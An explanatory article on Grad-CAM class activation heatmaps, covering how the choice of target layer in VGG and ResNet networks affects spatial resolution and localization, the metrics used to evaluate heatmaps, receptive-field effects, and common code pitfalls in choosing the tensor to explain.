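# Target layer choice and spatial resolution in class activation heatmaps

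## How a class activation heatmap is computed and measured

A class activation heatmap is a coloured overlay on a photograph that shows which regions support an image classifier's score for one class, such as "tiger cat". The classifier is a convolutional neural network, a stack of layers that turns pixels into class scores through many intermediate grids of numbers. Researchers use the heatmaps to work out why a network misclassified a picture and to catch networks that rely on the wrong evidence. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), who introduced the standard method in *Grad-CAM*, used heatmaps to find that a network for telling doctors from nurses relied on faces and hairstyles. Its training set was drawn from search-engine images in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the team balanced the training set, accuracy on a more even test set rose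 from 82% to 90%.

A class activation heatmap is made from a chosen layer of the network, and the same photograph and class give a different heatmap at each layer. Heatmaps from layers near the output show a few large, soft blobs, usually in roughly the right place. Those from layers near the input are much finer, but they tend to follow edges and textures whether or not these belong to the class. *Combi-CAM* (2026), a paper on guessing where a photograph was taken, notes that Grad-CAM works at any convolutional layer but that people typically apply it only to the last one.

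### Channels, grids and receptive fields

A convolutional layer slides small filters across its input. A 3 × 3 filter on a colour image holds 27 weights, nine each for red, green and blue (Birchfield, 2026, *Introduction to Computer Vision*). At every position, the layer multiplies those weights by the values underneath and adds the products to get a single number. The numbers from one filter form a two-dimensional grid called a feature map or *channel*. A layer has many filters, so it has many channels. The convolution is usually followed by a ReLU, a function that replaces every negative number with zero, so a large value in a channel means roughly that the filter's pattern is present at that spot.

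Two operations shrink the grid. *Stride* is the step the filter takes between positions, and a stride of 2 halves the width and height. *Max pooling* keeps only the largest value in each small window, and 2 × 2 windows also halve the width and height. Networks usually add channels as the grid shrinks, which Birchfield describes as trading a little detail at many positions for more detail at fewer positions.

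Two families of networks, VGG and ResNet, recur in the literature on heatmaps. The VGG networks, from *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014), were designed for an input of 224 × 224 pixels. Their convolutions preserve the size of the grid, and five max-pooling steps shrink it. The last convolution of VGG-16, the version with 16 weighted layers, comes before the fifth pooling step and so works on a 14 × 14 grid. The ResNet networks, from *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), shrink the grid to 7 × 7, mostly with strided convolutions. They then replace each channel with its average (*global average pooling*) and feed the averages to a final classifying layer.

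| Grid | Cells | Pixels per cell | Channels in VGG-16 | Channels in ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 × 224 | 50,176 | 1 × 1 | 64 | – |
| 112 × 112 | 12,544 | 2 × 2 | 128 | 64 |
| 56 × 56 | 3,136 | 4 × 4 | 256 | 256 (end of stage) |
| 28 × 28 | 784 | 8 × 8 | 512 | 512 (end of stage) |
| 14 × 14 | 196 | 16 × 16 | 512 (last convolution) | 1,024 (end of stage) |
| 7 × 7 | 49 | 32 × 32 | – | 2,048 (last stage) |

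Each row is a stage, a run of layers that share one grid size. Moving the target layer one or two layers towards the input often gains no resolution, because the new layer is still in the same stage.

The "pixels per cell" column gives the area a cell sits over, which is much smaller than its *receptive field*, the area that can affect its value. Simonyan and Zisserman point out that two stacked 3 × 3 convolutions cover 5 × 5 inputs, and three cover 7 × 7. Pooling makes the field grow faster. Over the thirteen convolutions and first four pooling steps of VGG-16, it grows to 196 × 196 pixels for a cell at the last convolution. The cell's value can therefore depend on most of the photograph, even though the cell sits over a 16-pixel square. A bright cell marks where a channel was active, but the pixels that made it active may be some distance away.

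### The Grad-CAM formulas

The original class activation mapping, by Zhou and colleagues, worked only for networks that end in global average pooling and a single classification layer, so other networks had to be modified and retrained first. Selvaraju and colleagues removed that restriction by using gradients. Here, a gradient is the rate at which the class score would change if one number inside the network changed slightly. It can be computed with backpropagation, which is already used to train the network.

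The method begins with a normal forward pass of the photograph through the network. Call the value of channel $k$ at position $(i,j)$ of the chosen layer $A^k_{ij}$, and the score for class $c$ $y^c$. A backward pass then gives the gradient of $y^c$ with respect to every $A^k_{ij}$. Grad-CAM averages these gradients over the $Z$ positions of each channel, which leaves one weight per channel:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i \sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

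Finally it adds up the channels, each multiplied by its weight, and sets negative totals to zero:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

For example, suppose a layer has two channels on a 2 × 2 grid, and the class is "tiger cat". The first channel, active on stripes, is 4 in the top left cell and 0 elsewhere. The second, active on dog muzzles, is 1 in the top left, 3 in the bottom right and 0 elsewhere. If the averaged gradients are 0.5 for stripes and −0.2 for muzzles, the top left cell gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. The bottom right gets −0.2 × 3 = −0.6, which the ReLU turns into 0. The heatmap for "tiger cat" is therefore nonzero only in the top left cell, where the stripes are.

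The final ReLU sets negative cells to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues reasoned that these cells probably belong to other classes in the picture. They tested the step by using the maps to draw boxes around objects in the ImageNet challenge's validation images. The error rate was 59.65% with the ReLU and 74.98% without it.

They also took the score before the softmax, the last step that turns scores into probabilities summing to one. The probability for "cat" can rise just because the score for "dog" fell, and using the raw score avoids this. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, instead differentiate the probability for every method they compare, so "Grad-CAM" maps in two papers can be based on slightly different quantities.

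For a network that ends in global average pooling, the formulas reduce to the older method. The score is, up to a constant, $\sum_k w_k^c \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{ij} A^k_{ij}$, where $w_k^c$ is the classifying layer's weight for channel $k$. Its derivative is $w_k^c/Z$ at every position, so $\alpha_k^c$ equals $w_k^c/Z$ and the map is Zhou's map times a constant. As Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues point out, the gradient at the last stage of a ResNet is therefore identical at every position of a channel, so averaging it loses nothing, and a method such as LayerCAM that gives each position its own weight has no variation to use.

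The two formulas don't change the size of the grid, so the map has one value for each cell in the target layer. That gives 196 values for the last convolution of VGG-16 and 49 for the last stage of a ResNet. The software then enlarges the map to the size of the photograph, usually by bilinear interpolation, which blends smoothly between neighbouring cells, and rescales the values for colouring. *Winsor-CAM* (2025) applies this procedure to every convolutional layer of a network, producing one map per layer, each at that layer's resolution until it is enlarged.

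Selvaraju and colleagues expected the last convolutional layers to offer the "best compromise between high-level semantics and detailed spatial information". They reasoned that deeper layers capture higher-level visual content, as earlier work had asserted, and that the fully connected layers after the convolutions discard position. They stated this in 2016, before anyone had measured Grad-CAM layer by layer on a large scale, and supported it only with example heatmaps, which the next section discusses. The reasoning had hardly changed ten years later. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) compares deep maps of 7 × 7 or 14 × 14 with shallow ones of 56 × 56, and describes the shallow ones as often noisy and less specific to the class.

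### Does the map land on the object?

Researchers need metrics to compare layers and to tell whether a sharper map is a better one. The most common metrics use datasets in which people have drawn a box or an outline around each object.

The *pointing game* tests whether the map's highest point lies on the object. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced the test, which counts a hit if the maximum falls on an annotated instance of the class and a miss otherwise. The score is hits divided by hits plus misses. The test needs almost no processing of the map, which makes it fair across very different methods, but it ignores everything except one point. Selvaraju and colleagues used a version that also credited a method for keeping its map weak when the class was absent from the picture, so their 70.58% for Grad-CAM is not comparable with ordinary pointing-game scores.

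The *energy share* uses the whole map and tests how much of its total value falls on the object. *Score-CAM* (2019) proposed it under the name "energy-based pointing game", and Pham (2023), in *Overview of Class Activation Maps for Visualization Explainability*, writes it in a form equivalent to

$$\text{energy share} = \frac{\sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{box}} L_{ij}}{\sum_{(i,j)} L_{ij}}$$

where $L$ is the enlarged map, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The trouble is that big objects score well for free. A completely uniform map gets 0.5 on an object that fills half the picture, and the *Score-CAM* experiments left out images in which the object took up more than half.

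*Lift* corrects for this by dividing the energy share by the object's share of the image area. A uniform map scores 1, so lift measures how much better a map does than a uniform one. If a dog fills half a photograph and receives 60% of the map's value, the lift is 1.2. If a tumour covers 4% of a scan and receives 12%, the lift is 3, although the energy share is far lower. The energy share cannot exceed 1, so the maximum lift depends on the object's size. It is 2 for the dog and 25 for the tumour. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues use lift because the objects in their two datasets differ so much in size.

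*Intersection over union*, or IoU, measures how closely the map matches the object's extent. The evaluator keeps only the cells or pixels above some fraction of the map's maximum, then divides the area where this region overlaps the annotation by the total area the two cover. A perfect match gives 1. The score depends partly on the cut-off, because a lower cut-off keeps a larger region of the same map. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues cut at half the maximum, while Selvaraju and colleagues cut at 15% and then drew a box around the largest connected piece.

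All four measures share the weakness that the annotation records where the object is, while the network may have used something else. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives the example of a car on a road. If the network recognised the car partly by the road, a map that correctly highlights the road scores lower for doing so. A map that always highlights the most prominent object will also score well even if the network relied on the background.

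Birchfield built a small test case with a known right answer. He trained a network to separate cats from automobiles after adding a white 5 × 5 square to the top left corner of every automobile training image. The network learned to use the square, scoring 98.0% on test images with it and 63.0% on images without it. On the marked images, Grad-CAM's highest point always fell inside the square. A pointing game scored against a box around the car would have counted those maps as misses wherever the box did not reach the corner, even though they correctly showed what the network was using. On images without the square, the peak still fell in that corner 92% of the time. Birchfield takes this as a sign that the network's internal processing is tied to that location, but it also means that a Grad-CAM peak can fall on pixels that contain no evidence.

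### Does the map depend on the network?

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two metrics that don't require human annotation, *deletion* and *insertion*. Deletion tests whether the class prediction depends on the pixels that the map ranks highest. The evaluator removes pixels in order of importance and plots the class probability as they are removed. If the map is good, the probability falls sharply early on, so a small area under the curve is better. Insertion tests whether the top-ranked pixels are enough to restore the class probability. The evaluator adds pixels in the same order, and a large area under the curve is better.

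The result depends on how pixels are removed. Petsiuk and colleagues replace deleted pixels with a constant value, because a good classifier can infer what is in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. For insertion, they start from a heavily blurred copy of the image, because on a blank canvas the shape of the inserted region can itself affect the classification. For example, the network may classify an oval patch as a balloon. Both procedures give the network images unlike those it was trained on, which is why Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues also treat these scores as imperfect. Pham raises a more serious objection from work by Poppi and colleagues, that insertion and deletion can be manipulated to produce artificially high results.

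The *weight randomization test* is a more basic check of whether the heatmap depends on what the network has learned. The concern arose when Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, compared the output of several explanation methods with that of a plain edge detector, which is untrained and uses no classifier. Some of the pictures looked strikingly alike, so a map can trace an object accurately and still contain almost no information about the model.

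The randomization test replaces a network's learned weights with random ones to check whether the heatmap changes. In the cascading version, the tester randomizes the top layer, recomputes the heatmap for the same image and class, then randomizes the next layer down as well, and continues until the whole network is random. In the independent version, the tester randomizes one layer at a time and leaves the rest as trained, which shows which layers the heatmap depends on. For example, the gradient explanation of a two-input linear model $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ is the pair $(w_1, w_2)$, so changing the weights must change the explanation. A heatmap that stays the same as the weights are randomized does not depend on what the network learned, so it cannot help anyone debug the network.

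Adebayo and colleagues compared the old and new maps using the rank correlation between their pixels, a structural similarity index that compares local patterns, and a correlation between their edge directions. They computed the rank correlation both with and without the signs of the values. For some methods, the correlation with signs fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, while the correlation without signs stayed high. The outline of the bird in the test photograph was still visible after several blocks of layers had lost their training, so a reader judging by eye would have missed the change.

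*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes the randomization test as a necessary condition that even the most naive explanation method should meet. Grad-CAM's maps change under the test, but those of its sharpened variant, Guided Grad-CAM, barely do. A map can change completely when the weights change and still highlight the wrong place for the trained network, so randomization results should be read alongside the localization and deletion scores.

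## What a heatmap loses when an earlier layer is chosen

Grad-CAM heatmaps get worse as the target layer moves towards the input. Selvaraju and colleagues showed this in the appendix to their 2016 paper, using "tiger cat" heatmaps from successive convolutional layers of VGG-16 and of AlexNet, an older network with five convolutional layers. The deepest layer usually gave the best-looking map. In a 200-layer ResNet, maps from throughout the last stage located both the cat and the dog, but maps from earlier stages failed to. Neighbouring layers mostly gave similar maps, with large changes where the grid shrinks. ResNets with 18 and 50 layers showed the same trend. The evidence consists of heatmaps for a handful of photographs, and the appendix gives no accuracy figures for the earlier layers.

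Selvaraju and colleagues attribute the decline to the channels. Shallow layers have small receptive fields, so their channels respond to local patterns that many classes share. Later work found that the weights are also a cause, because the gradient at an early layer varies in size and sign from place to place, so its average makes a poor weight for the channel. A better method can fix the weights, but no set of weights will pick out a cat if every channel responds to the cat and the sofa alike.

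### Early channels respond to patterns that many classes share

In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) measured what individual channels respond to. They ran networks on images labelled with 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. For each channel, they enlarged the grid to image size, kept only values in the channel's top 0.5%, and compared the remaining region with the labels. A channel counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if the IoU was above 0.04. This threshold is low, but the networks ranked in the same order at other thresholds.

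In AlexNet's first convolutional layer, 36 of the 96 channels matched a colour, 19 a texture and only 2 an object. In the fifth layer, 12 of the 256 channels matched a colour, 23 a texture and 114 an object. The change is gradual, and 109 of the 384 channels in the third layer already matched an object.

A heatmap is a weighted sum of channels, so it can only highlight what the channels respond to. A channel that responds to dark diagonal stripes will be active on a tiger cat, but also on a deck chair or the shadow of a blind. A positive weight for "tiger cat" brightens all three, and the deck chair stays dark only if some other channel has a negative weight and is active in the same place.

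*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), a comparison of 162 models, also suggests that early features are generic. It scores how widely the dimensions of a model's internal representation recur in other models. The average score fell from 0.377 near the input to 0.196 in the last layer before the classifier. Human raters labelled only 19% of the dimensions in that last layer as semantic, so deep layers are not purely about objects.

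A map of edges can still be a correct explanation. *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (2026) argues that features from any layer can explain the output, because the rest of the network is a function of them. By the paper's own measure, attribution error, the layers do not differ in quality, only in how far they have extracted the features. On this view, a map that highlights the outline of a cat's ears may correctly describe the evidence at that layer, even if the user learns little about cats from it. This is true only if the method divides the score correctly among the features, and it is doubtful that Grad-CAM's averaged weights do so at early layers.

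### Averaging loses nothing next to the pooling layer

At the last stage of a ResNet, as the previous section showed, the gradient for channel $k$ is $w_k^c/Z$ at every position, so averaging changes nothing. Grad-CAM therefore gives the same result there as HiResCAM, a method that multiplies gradient and activation position by position and then adds up the channels:

$$\sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\,A^k_{ij} \;=\; \frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij} \;=\; \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k_{ij}$$

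The right-hand side is the Grad-CAM map before its final ReLU. Its values sum to the class score minus the classifier's constant term, so at this layer the map divides the score, apart from that constant, exactly among the cells. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues conclude that any extra spatial information must come from a layer that does not feed directly into the pooling.

LayerCAM uses only the positive part of the gradient at each position. At this layer the gradient is the same everywhere in a channel, so LayerCAM keeps the weighted contributions of channels with positive weights and drops those with negative weights. In the earlier example, the weights are 0.5 for stripes and −0.2 for dog muzzles. In a cell where the stripe activation is 1 and the muzzle activation is 3, Grad-CAM gives 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, which the ReLU turns into 0, while LayerCAM gives 0.5. LayerCAM therefore adds no detail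 here and ignores the evidence against the class.

In VGG-16, the last convolution feeds a max-pooling step and then a fully connected layer, which has a separate weight for each position. Max pooling sends the gradient back only to the largest value in each 2 × 2 window, so at most 49 of the 196 positions in a channel receive any gradient. Averaging the gradient over a channel therefore hides a lot of variation, even at the usual target layer of VGG-16.

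The gradient within a channel generally varies more from place to place in earlier layers. A cell in an early layer affects the score through many later convolutions, and the ReLUs along the way pass or block parts of that influence depending on what is nearby in the image. In a single channel, the gradient may be positive over a cat's ear and negative over a cushion, so its average can be close to zero even though the channel affects the score in both places.

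Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues arranged the gradients in a matrix with one row per position and one column per channel, then found the single spatial pattern that best fits all the channels at once. On real images, this pattern captured 30–35% of the gradient's energy (the sum of its squared values). Grad-CAM's averaging uses a flat pattern instead, which can't capture more than the best one, so it discards at least about two-thirds of the energy. However, maps from a few leading patterns located objects better than maps from the full gradient, so discarding some of the energy can help.

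### Shattered gradients

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021) argue in *Relevance-CAM* that the poor weights come from the "shattered gradient" problem, in which gradients become noisy and discontinuous as a network gets deeper. They plotted Grad-CAM's channel weights for a photograph of a tench, a kind of fish. In the last stage of the network, the three channels with the largest weights all located the fish. One stage earlier, the weights were noisy and flat across the channels, and even the channel with the largest weight did not locate the fish.

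Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) introduced the term "shattered gradients" in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, a study of why deep networks are hard to train. They fed small networks 256 closely spaced numbers and computed the gradient at each one. Neighbouring inputs had similar gradients in a network with one hidden layer, but with 24 layers the gradients looked like white noise. They proved that, under simplifying assumptions, the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs falls as $1/2^L$, where $L$ is the number of layers between the unit and the output. In ResNets with batch normalization and suitable rescaling, it falls only as about $1/\sqrt{L}$.

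The shattering results only weakly support the heatmap claim. The proofs describe networks with random initial weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expected shattering to decrease during training. They also compared gradients at different inputs, whereas Grad-CAM averages over positions within one input. Lee and colleagues' tables and examples rely heavily on ResNet-50, and residual networks resist shattering best. Only three residual blocks lie between ResNet-50's third stage and the pooling layer. Lee and colleagues did plot noisy weights, but the possibility that an average summarizes the gradients poorly explains them at least as well as shattering does.

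### How much accuracy each layer loses

Relevance-CAM, the method that Lee and colleagues propose, keeps one weight per channel but does not use the gradient. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score backwards and divides it among the inputs of each unit in proportion to their positive contributions:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w^+_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} w^+_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

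Here $x_i$ is the activation of input $i$, $w^+_{ij}$ is the positive part of its weight into unit $j$, and $R$ is relevance. If a unit has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. To make the result depend on the class, the method starts with the target class's score as its relevance and spreads the negative of that score over all the other classes. A channel's weight is its relevance summed over positions.

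Lee and colleagues compared the methods on 2,000 ImageNet images that ResNet-50 had classified correctly. The table gives the IoU between the heatmap and the bounding box at each of the four stages. Grad-CAM++ refines the gradient average with higher-order derivatives. Score-CAM weights each channel by how the class score responds when that channel masks the image, and uses no gradients.

| Target layer | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Score-CAM | Relevance-CAM |
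|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 (56 × 56) | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Stage 2 (28 × 28) | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Stage 3 (14 × 14) | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Stage 4 (7 × 7) | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

Within each row, the methods use the same channels with one weight per channel, and differ only in those weights. At stage 1, changing the weights raises the IoU from 0.12 to 0.30, which recovers about four-fifths of the gap to the last stage's 0.34. On this test, most of what Grad-CAM loses in ResNet-50 comes from its weights rather than the channels.

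Score-CAM doesn't use gradients, but its heatmaps also get worse at layers closer to the input, so gradients are only part of the problem. In the paper's supplement, Lee and colleagues explain that Score-CAM scores each channel separately, while relevance propagation accounts for the other channels in the layer.

The IoU test penalises a map that traces an object's outline without filling the box, so a shallow map can score badly while lying entirely on the object. It is also a weak test of whether a map is specific to a class. Most ImageNet images contain only one class, as Selvaraju and colleagues point out, so a map that highlights whatever is prominent can score well.

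Lee and colleagues use example images as evidence that shallow channels carry class information. In a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, Relevance-CAM separated the two animals even at stage 1. They argue that this would be impossible if the channels contained only general edges and textures, because a single weight per channel cannot add spatial information from deeper layers. But zebras and elephants have very different textures, so ordinary texture channels could separate them. Another example, a magpie on a rod, fits this explanation. The heatmaps from stages 3 and 4 highlighted only the bird, the rod began to appear at stage 2, and both were clearly highlighted at stage 1.

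The result also depends on the network. Lee and colleagues kept the half of the pixels that scored highest in each map, masked the rest, and recorded the average percentage drop in the class probability, where a smaller drop is better.

| Network and layer | Grad-CAM | Relevance-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, stage 2 (28 × 28) | 74.9 | 39.0 |
| ResNet-50, stage 4 (7 × 7) | 23.1 | 21.5 |
| VGG-16, third max-pooling layer (28 × 28) | 85.4 | 72.3 |
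| VGG-16, fifth max-pooling layer (7 × 7) | 23.2 | 22.4 |

On the same 28 × 28 grid, better weights recover about 70% of what Grad-CAM loses in ResNet-50 but only about 20% in VGG-16. Lee and colleagues conclude that the middle layers of VGG-16 extract much less class-specific information. I would not rely on the exact percentages, because Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues leave this metric out of their own tests and say later work found a flaw in it.

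In *Rethinking Class Activation Maps for Segmentation*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tested Grad-CAM maps from each stage of VGG-16 on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs with pixel-level outlines of 20 object classes. They turned each map into a region with an automatic threshold and computed the mean IoU over the classes. From the first stage to the fifth, the scores were 10.1%, 10.9%, 11.7%, 14.0% and 25.3%. Nearly three-quarters of the drop from the fifth stage to the first occurs between the fifth and the fourth. This fits the pictures from 2016, although with only one layer tested per stage, we can't tell whether the maps change gradually within a stage.

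Dong and colleagues disagree that channel-wide weights are useless in shallow layers. Their method, LTGrad-CAM, removes every negative gradient, and optionally the smallest positive ones, before averaging. This stops positive and negative gradients from cancelling, but still leaves one weight per channel. The method then adds the maps from all five stages.

Without the gradient filter, the sum of the five Grad-CAM maps scored 21.6%, worse than the last stage alone. Removing negative gradients raised the sum's score to 26.9%, and also removing the lowest 20% of positive gradients raised it to 28.3%. Filtering the last stage alone gave 26.2%, so most of the improvement at 28.3% required the shallow layers or the stronger filter. LayerCAM over the same five stages scored higher, at 30.8%.

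The order reversed on KSDD2, a set of photographs of industrial surfaces with small defects, where LTGrad-CAM scored 35.4%, LayerCAM 28.9% and ordinary Grad-CAM 25.7%. Dong and colleagues take these results to show that shallow layers hold usable meaning despite their noise. They report no scores for a filtered shallow layer on its own, so the results only support using shallow layers alongside a deep one.

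### Which tensor the code reads

In code, "the last layer" can refer to several different tensors (arrays of numbers), which give different maps. The documentation of the pytorch-grad-cam library, Gildenblat and contributors' *Advanced AI explainability for PyTorch* (2021), tells users to choose the target layer. The common choices it lists include `model.layer4[-1]`, the last block of the last stage, for ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, and `model.features[-1]`, the last entry in the convolutional part of the network, for VGG, DenseNet-161 and MobileNet.

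In the standard torchvision version of VGG-16, the last entry in the feature module is the fifth max-pooling layer, which gives a 7 × 7 map. Selvaraju and colleagues used the last convolutional layer, which gives a 14 × 14 map. Two people can therefore both report "Grad-CAM at the last layer of VGG-16" when one map has four times as many cells as the other.

The heatmap also depends on whether the tensor comes before or after the activation function. Selvaraju and colleagues used the values after the ReLU, which are never negative. If the code instead uses the values just before a ReLU that feeds global average pooling, the gradient is $w_k^c/Z$ where the value is positive and zero where it is negative. A channel that is positive in a quarter of its cells therefore gets a quarter of its proper weight. A negative value times a negative weight also gives a positive number, so a cell can light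 up where the ReLU outputs zero. HiResCAM avoids both errors because it multiplies each value by its own gradient, so cells with negative values contribute zero. These errors can occur with torchvision's DenseNet, because the last entry of `features` is a normalization layer and the final ReLU comes after it.

XGrad-CAM divides by the sum of a channel's activations and assumes that none are negative. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues applied it to a tensor from before the activation function, where negative values can bring that sum close to zero. On brain scans, XGrad-CAM had a lift of 0.65, worse than a uniform map. They report the figure but do not count it as evidence against the method in the networks it was designed for.

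In a ResNet, the user also has to choose between a block's output and a convolution inside it. Each block adds the result of its convolutions to its own input, which a skip connection carries unchanged, and then applies a ReLU. `model.layer4[-1]` gives the result after the ReLU, and this is the tensor for which averaging loses nothing. The last convolution inside the block gives only what that block adds, so its map leaves out everything that earlier blocks passed along. The grid size can also differ within a block. For example, the first convolution of the last stage in torchvision's ResNet-50 still works on 14 × 14 cells, and the next one shrinks the grid.

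Code that searches for convolutions automatically can pick up tensors with no spatial information. EfficientNet and some other networks contain squeeze-and-excitation blocks, which average each channel to a single number and use these averages to set each channel's scale. Many implementations write the small layers in these blocks as convolutions on a 1 × 1 grid. A heatmap from such a layer has only one value, so enlarging it colours the whole photograph uniformly. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues exclude these tensors and take the deepest convolutional layer at each remaining grid size.

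Gildenblat and contributors suggest that users who are unsure which layer will work best pass several, and the library then averages the maps. Dong and colleagues' results are a reason for caution here, since simply adding Grad-CAM maps from shallower stages of VGG-16 gave a worse result than the last stage alone. Gildenblat and contributors also note that LayerCAM works better than other methods "especially in lower layers".

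## How the size of the feature grid limits localization

A heatmap has only one value per grid cell, so it cannot show where inside a cell the evidence lies. This matters little for a dog that fills half the photograph, but a small tumour may fit inside one grid cell.

### Counting the cells in a target

Suppose the network's input has $P$ pixels and the target layer has a grid of $H \times W$ cells. Each cell sits over $P/(HW)$ pixels. A target that covers a fraction $\rho$ of the image has $\rho P$ pixels, so its area in cells is

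$$n = \frac{\rho P}{P/(HW)} = \rho H W$$

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues use this count to decide which layers to explain. The table lists the count for two targets in a 224 × 224 image. The smaller target covers 1.41% of the image, the average for the pituitary tumours in their brain scans, and has the area of a square 27 pixels wide. The larger covers 44.4%, the average for the objects in their PASCAL VOC photographs, equivalent to a square 149 pixels wide.

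| Grid | Cell width | Small target (1.41%) | Large target (44.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 32 pixels | 0.69 cells | 21.8 cells |
| 14 × 14 | 16 pixels | 2.8 cells | 87 cells |
| 28 × 28 | 8 pixels | 11.1 cells | 348 cells |

The count measures area, so a target can touch more cells than the count suggests. The 27-pixel square may fit inside one 32-pixel cell or straddle the corner where four cells meet. The fraction $\rho$ must also be measured on the image that the network receives, because cropping around the target raises it and padding the photograph lowers it. Stretching the whole photograph leaves it unchanged.

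A finer grid seems to improve localization. In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, the paper that introduced class activation mapping, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) removed the last layers of GoogLeNet so that its final grid grew from 7 × 7 to 14 × 14. They then added a new convolution and trained the network further. With five guesses per ImageNet image, localization error fell from 49.3% to 43.0%, even though classification error rose from 11.3% to 13.2%. A guess counted only if it had both the right class and a good box, so the better boxes more than made up for the worse classification. Zhou and colleagues credit the finer grid, which is plausible, although the new convolution and the extra training may also have contributed.

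### A cell responds to pixels far outside its own square

The *spacing* of a grid is the distance in image pixels between the centres of neighbouring cells. It is easy to confuse with the width of the receptive field. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive both from the filter width $k_l$ and stride $s_l$ of each layer. For a plain stack of $L$ layers, the spacing $S$ and the width of the receptive field $r$ are

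$$S = \prod_{l=1}^{L} s_l, \qquad r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

Only strides increase the spacing between cells, but every filter wider than one cell widens the receptive field. For example, a 3 × 3 convolution with a stride of 1, applied to cells 16 pixels apart, widens the field by 2 × 16 = 32 pixels without changing the spacing. Deeper networks can therefore have much wider fields at the same spacing. In the networks that Araujo and colleagues analysed, the final cells are all 32 pixels apart, but the field is 212 pixels wide in VGG-16, 483 in ResNet-50 and 1,027 in ResNet-101. On a 224-pixel image, every cell in ResNet-50's last grid can respond to the whole picture.

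Pixels near the middle of a cell's receptive field have more influence because more paths connect them to the cell. In one dimension, with four layers of filters two pixels wide, the five input pixels have 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 paths to the output. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) showed that, under simplifying assumptions, the influence approaches a bell curve. The curve's width grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the full field grows in proportion to that number.

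They also measured the influence in a ResNet trained to label street scenes, whose grid cells are spaced 16 pixels apart and have a receptive field 505 pixels wide. The region with noticeable influence on the central cell was about 100 pixels across before training and almost 150 after. That is much smaller than the full receptive field but still about nine cells wide. If the influence exactly followed a bell curve of that width, the 16-pixel square under the cell would account for less than 5% of it.

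Luo and colleagues measured only the central cell. In *FAME*, Zhang and Günther (2026) examined cells across the grid. They altered the image in small steps to push one cell's activations towards zero, then recorded which pixels had changed. In a photograph of a bear, some cells of ResNet-101's 7 × 7 grid depended mainly on the head or an ear, and others on much of the body and the background. In face-recognition networks with 50 and 101 layers, cells in the top row depended on the middle of the face, while the corresponding cells in a 34-layer network depended mostly on the part of the image they covered. Zhang and Günther conclude that class activation maps are unreliable for deep networks. Their examples show that the evidence for a bright cell can lie well away from it, but one photograph and one face are too few to show how often this happens.

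A heatmap can also highlight pixels that the network does not use. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, trained a VGG-like network that could not use the lower part of the image and found positive heatmap values there. Grad-CAM's channel-wide weights can cause this even without wide receptive fields, because they also brighten active cells that the later layers ignore.

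Spacing and receptive field can also be changed separately. *Dilated Residual Networks* (Yu, Koltun and Funkhouser, 2017) removed the strides from the last two stages of ResNets, which enlarged the final grid from 7 × 7 to 28 × 28. Removing the strides alone would have shrunk the receptive fields, so the paper also dilated the later filters, spreading out their weights to compensate. The networks kept the same number of layers and weights, and their heatmaps were visibly sharper. Classification also improved, with the error of the 18-layer version falling from 30.4% to 28.0%.

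In such a network, the small target in the table would cover 11 cells instead of 0.69. However, Yu and colleagues trained their networks with dilation from the start, so a user cannot simply switch it on for an existing heatmap. Dilation also left grid-like patterns in the maps, which they removed by changing the early layers and adding layers at the end.

### Does a target need four cells?

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues argue that a map from the deepest layer becomes unreliable when the target covers fewer than about four cells. Bilinear enlargement leaves the map's highest point at the centre of the brightest cell, so the pointing game counts a hit only if the target contains that centre. A target narrower than one cell may lie between two centres. An interval two cells long always contains a centre, so they require two cells in each direction, or four cells in total.

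Even an interval one cell long always contains a cell centre. If the centres are at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, for example, the interval from 0.7 to 1.7 contains the one at 1.5. A square target with the area of one cell is therefore large enough to contain a centre. An interval two cells long always contains a whole cell. The interval from 0.7 to 2.7, for example, contains the cell from 1 to 2. This is useful because no background lies directly under that cell, but the pointing game does not require it.

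Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues add that each cell in the deepest grid combines a 2 × 2 block from the grid before it. This doesn't change the distance between the centres, so it doesn't fix the argument. They describe the argument as geometric rather than as a theorem.

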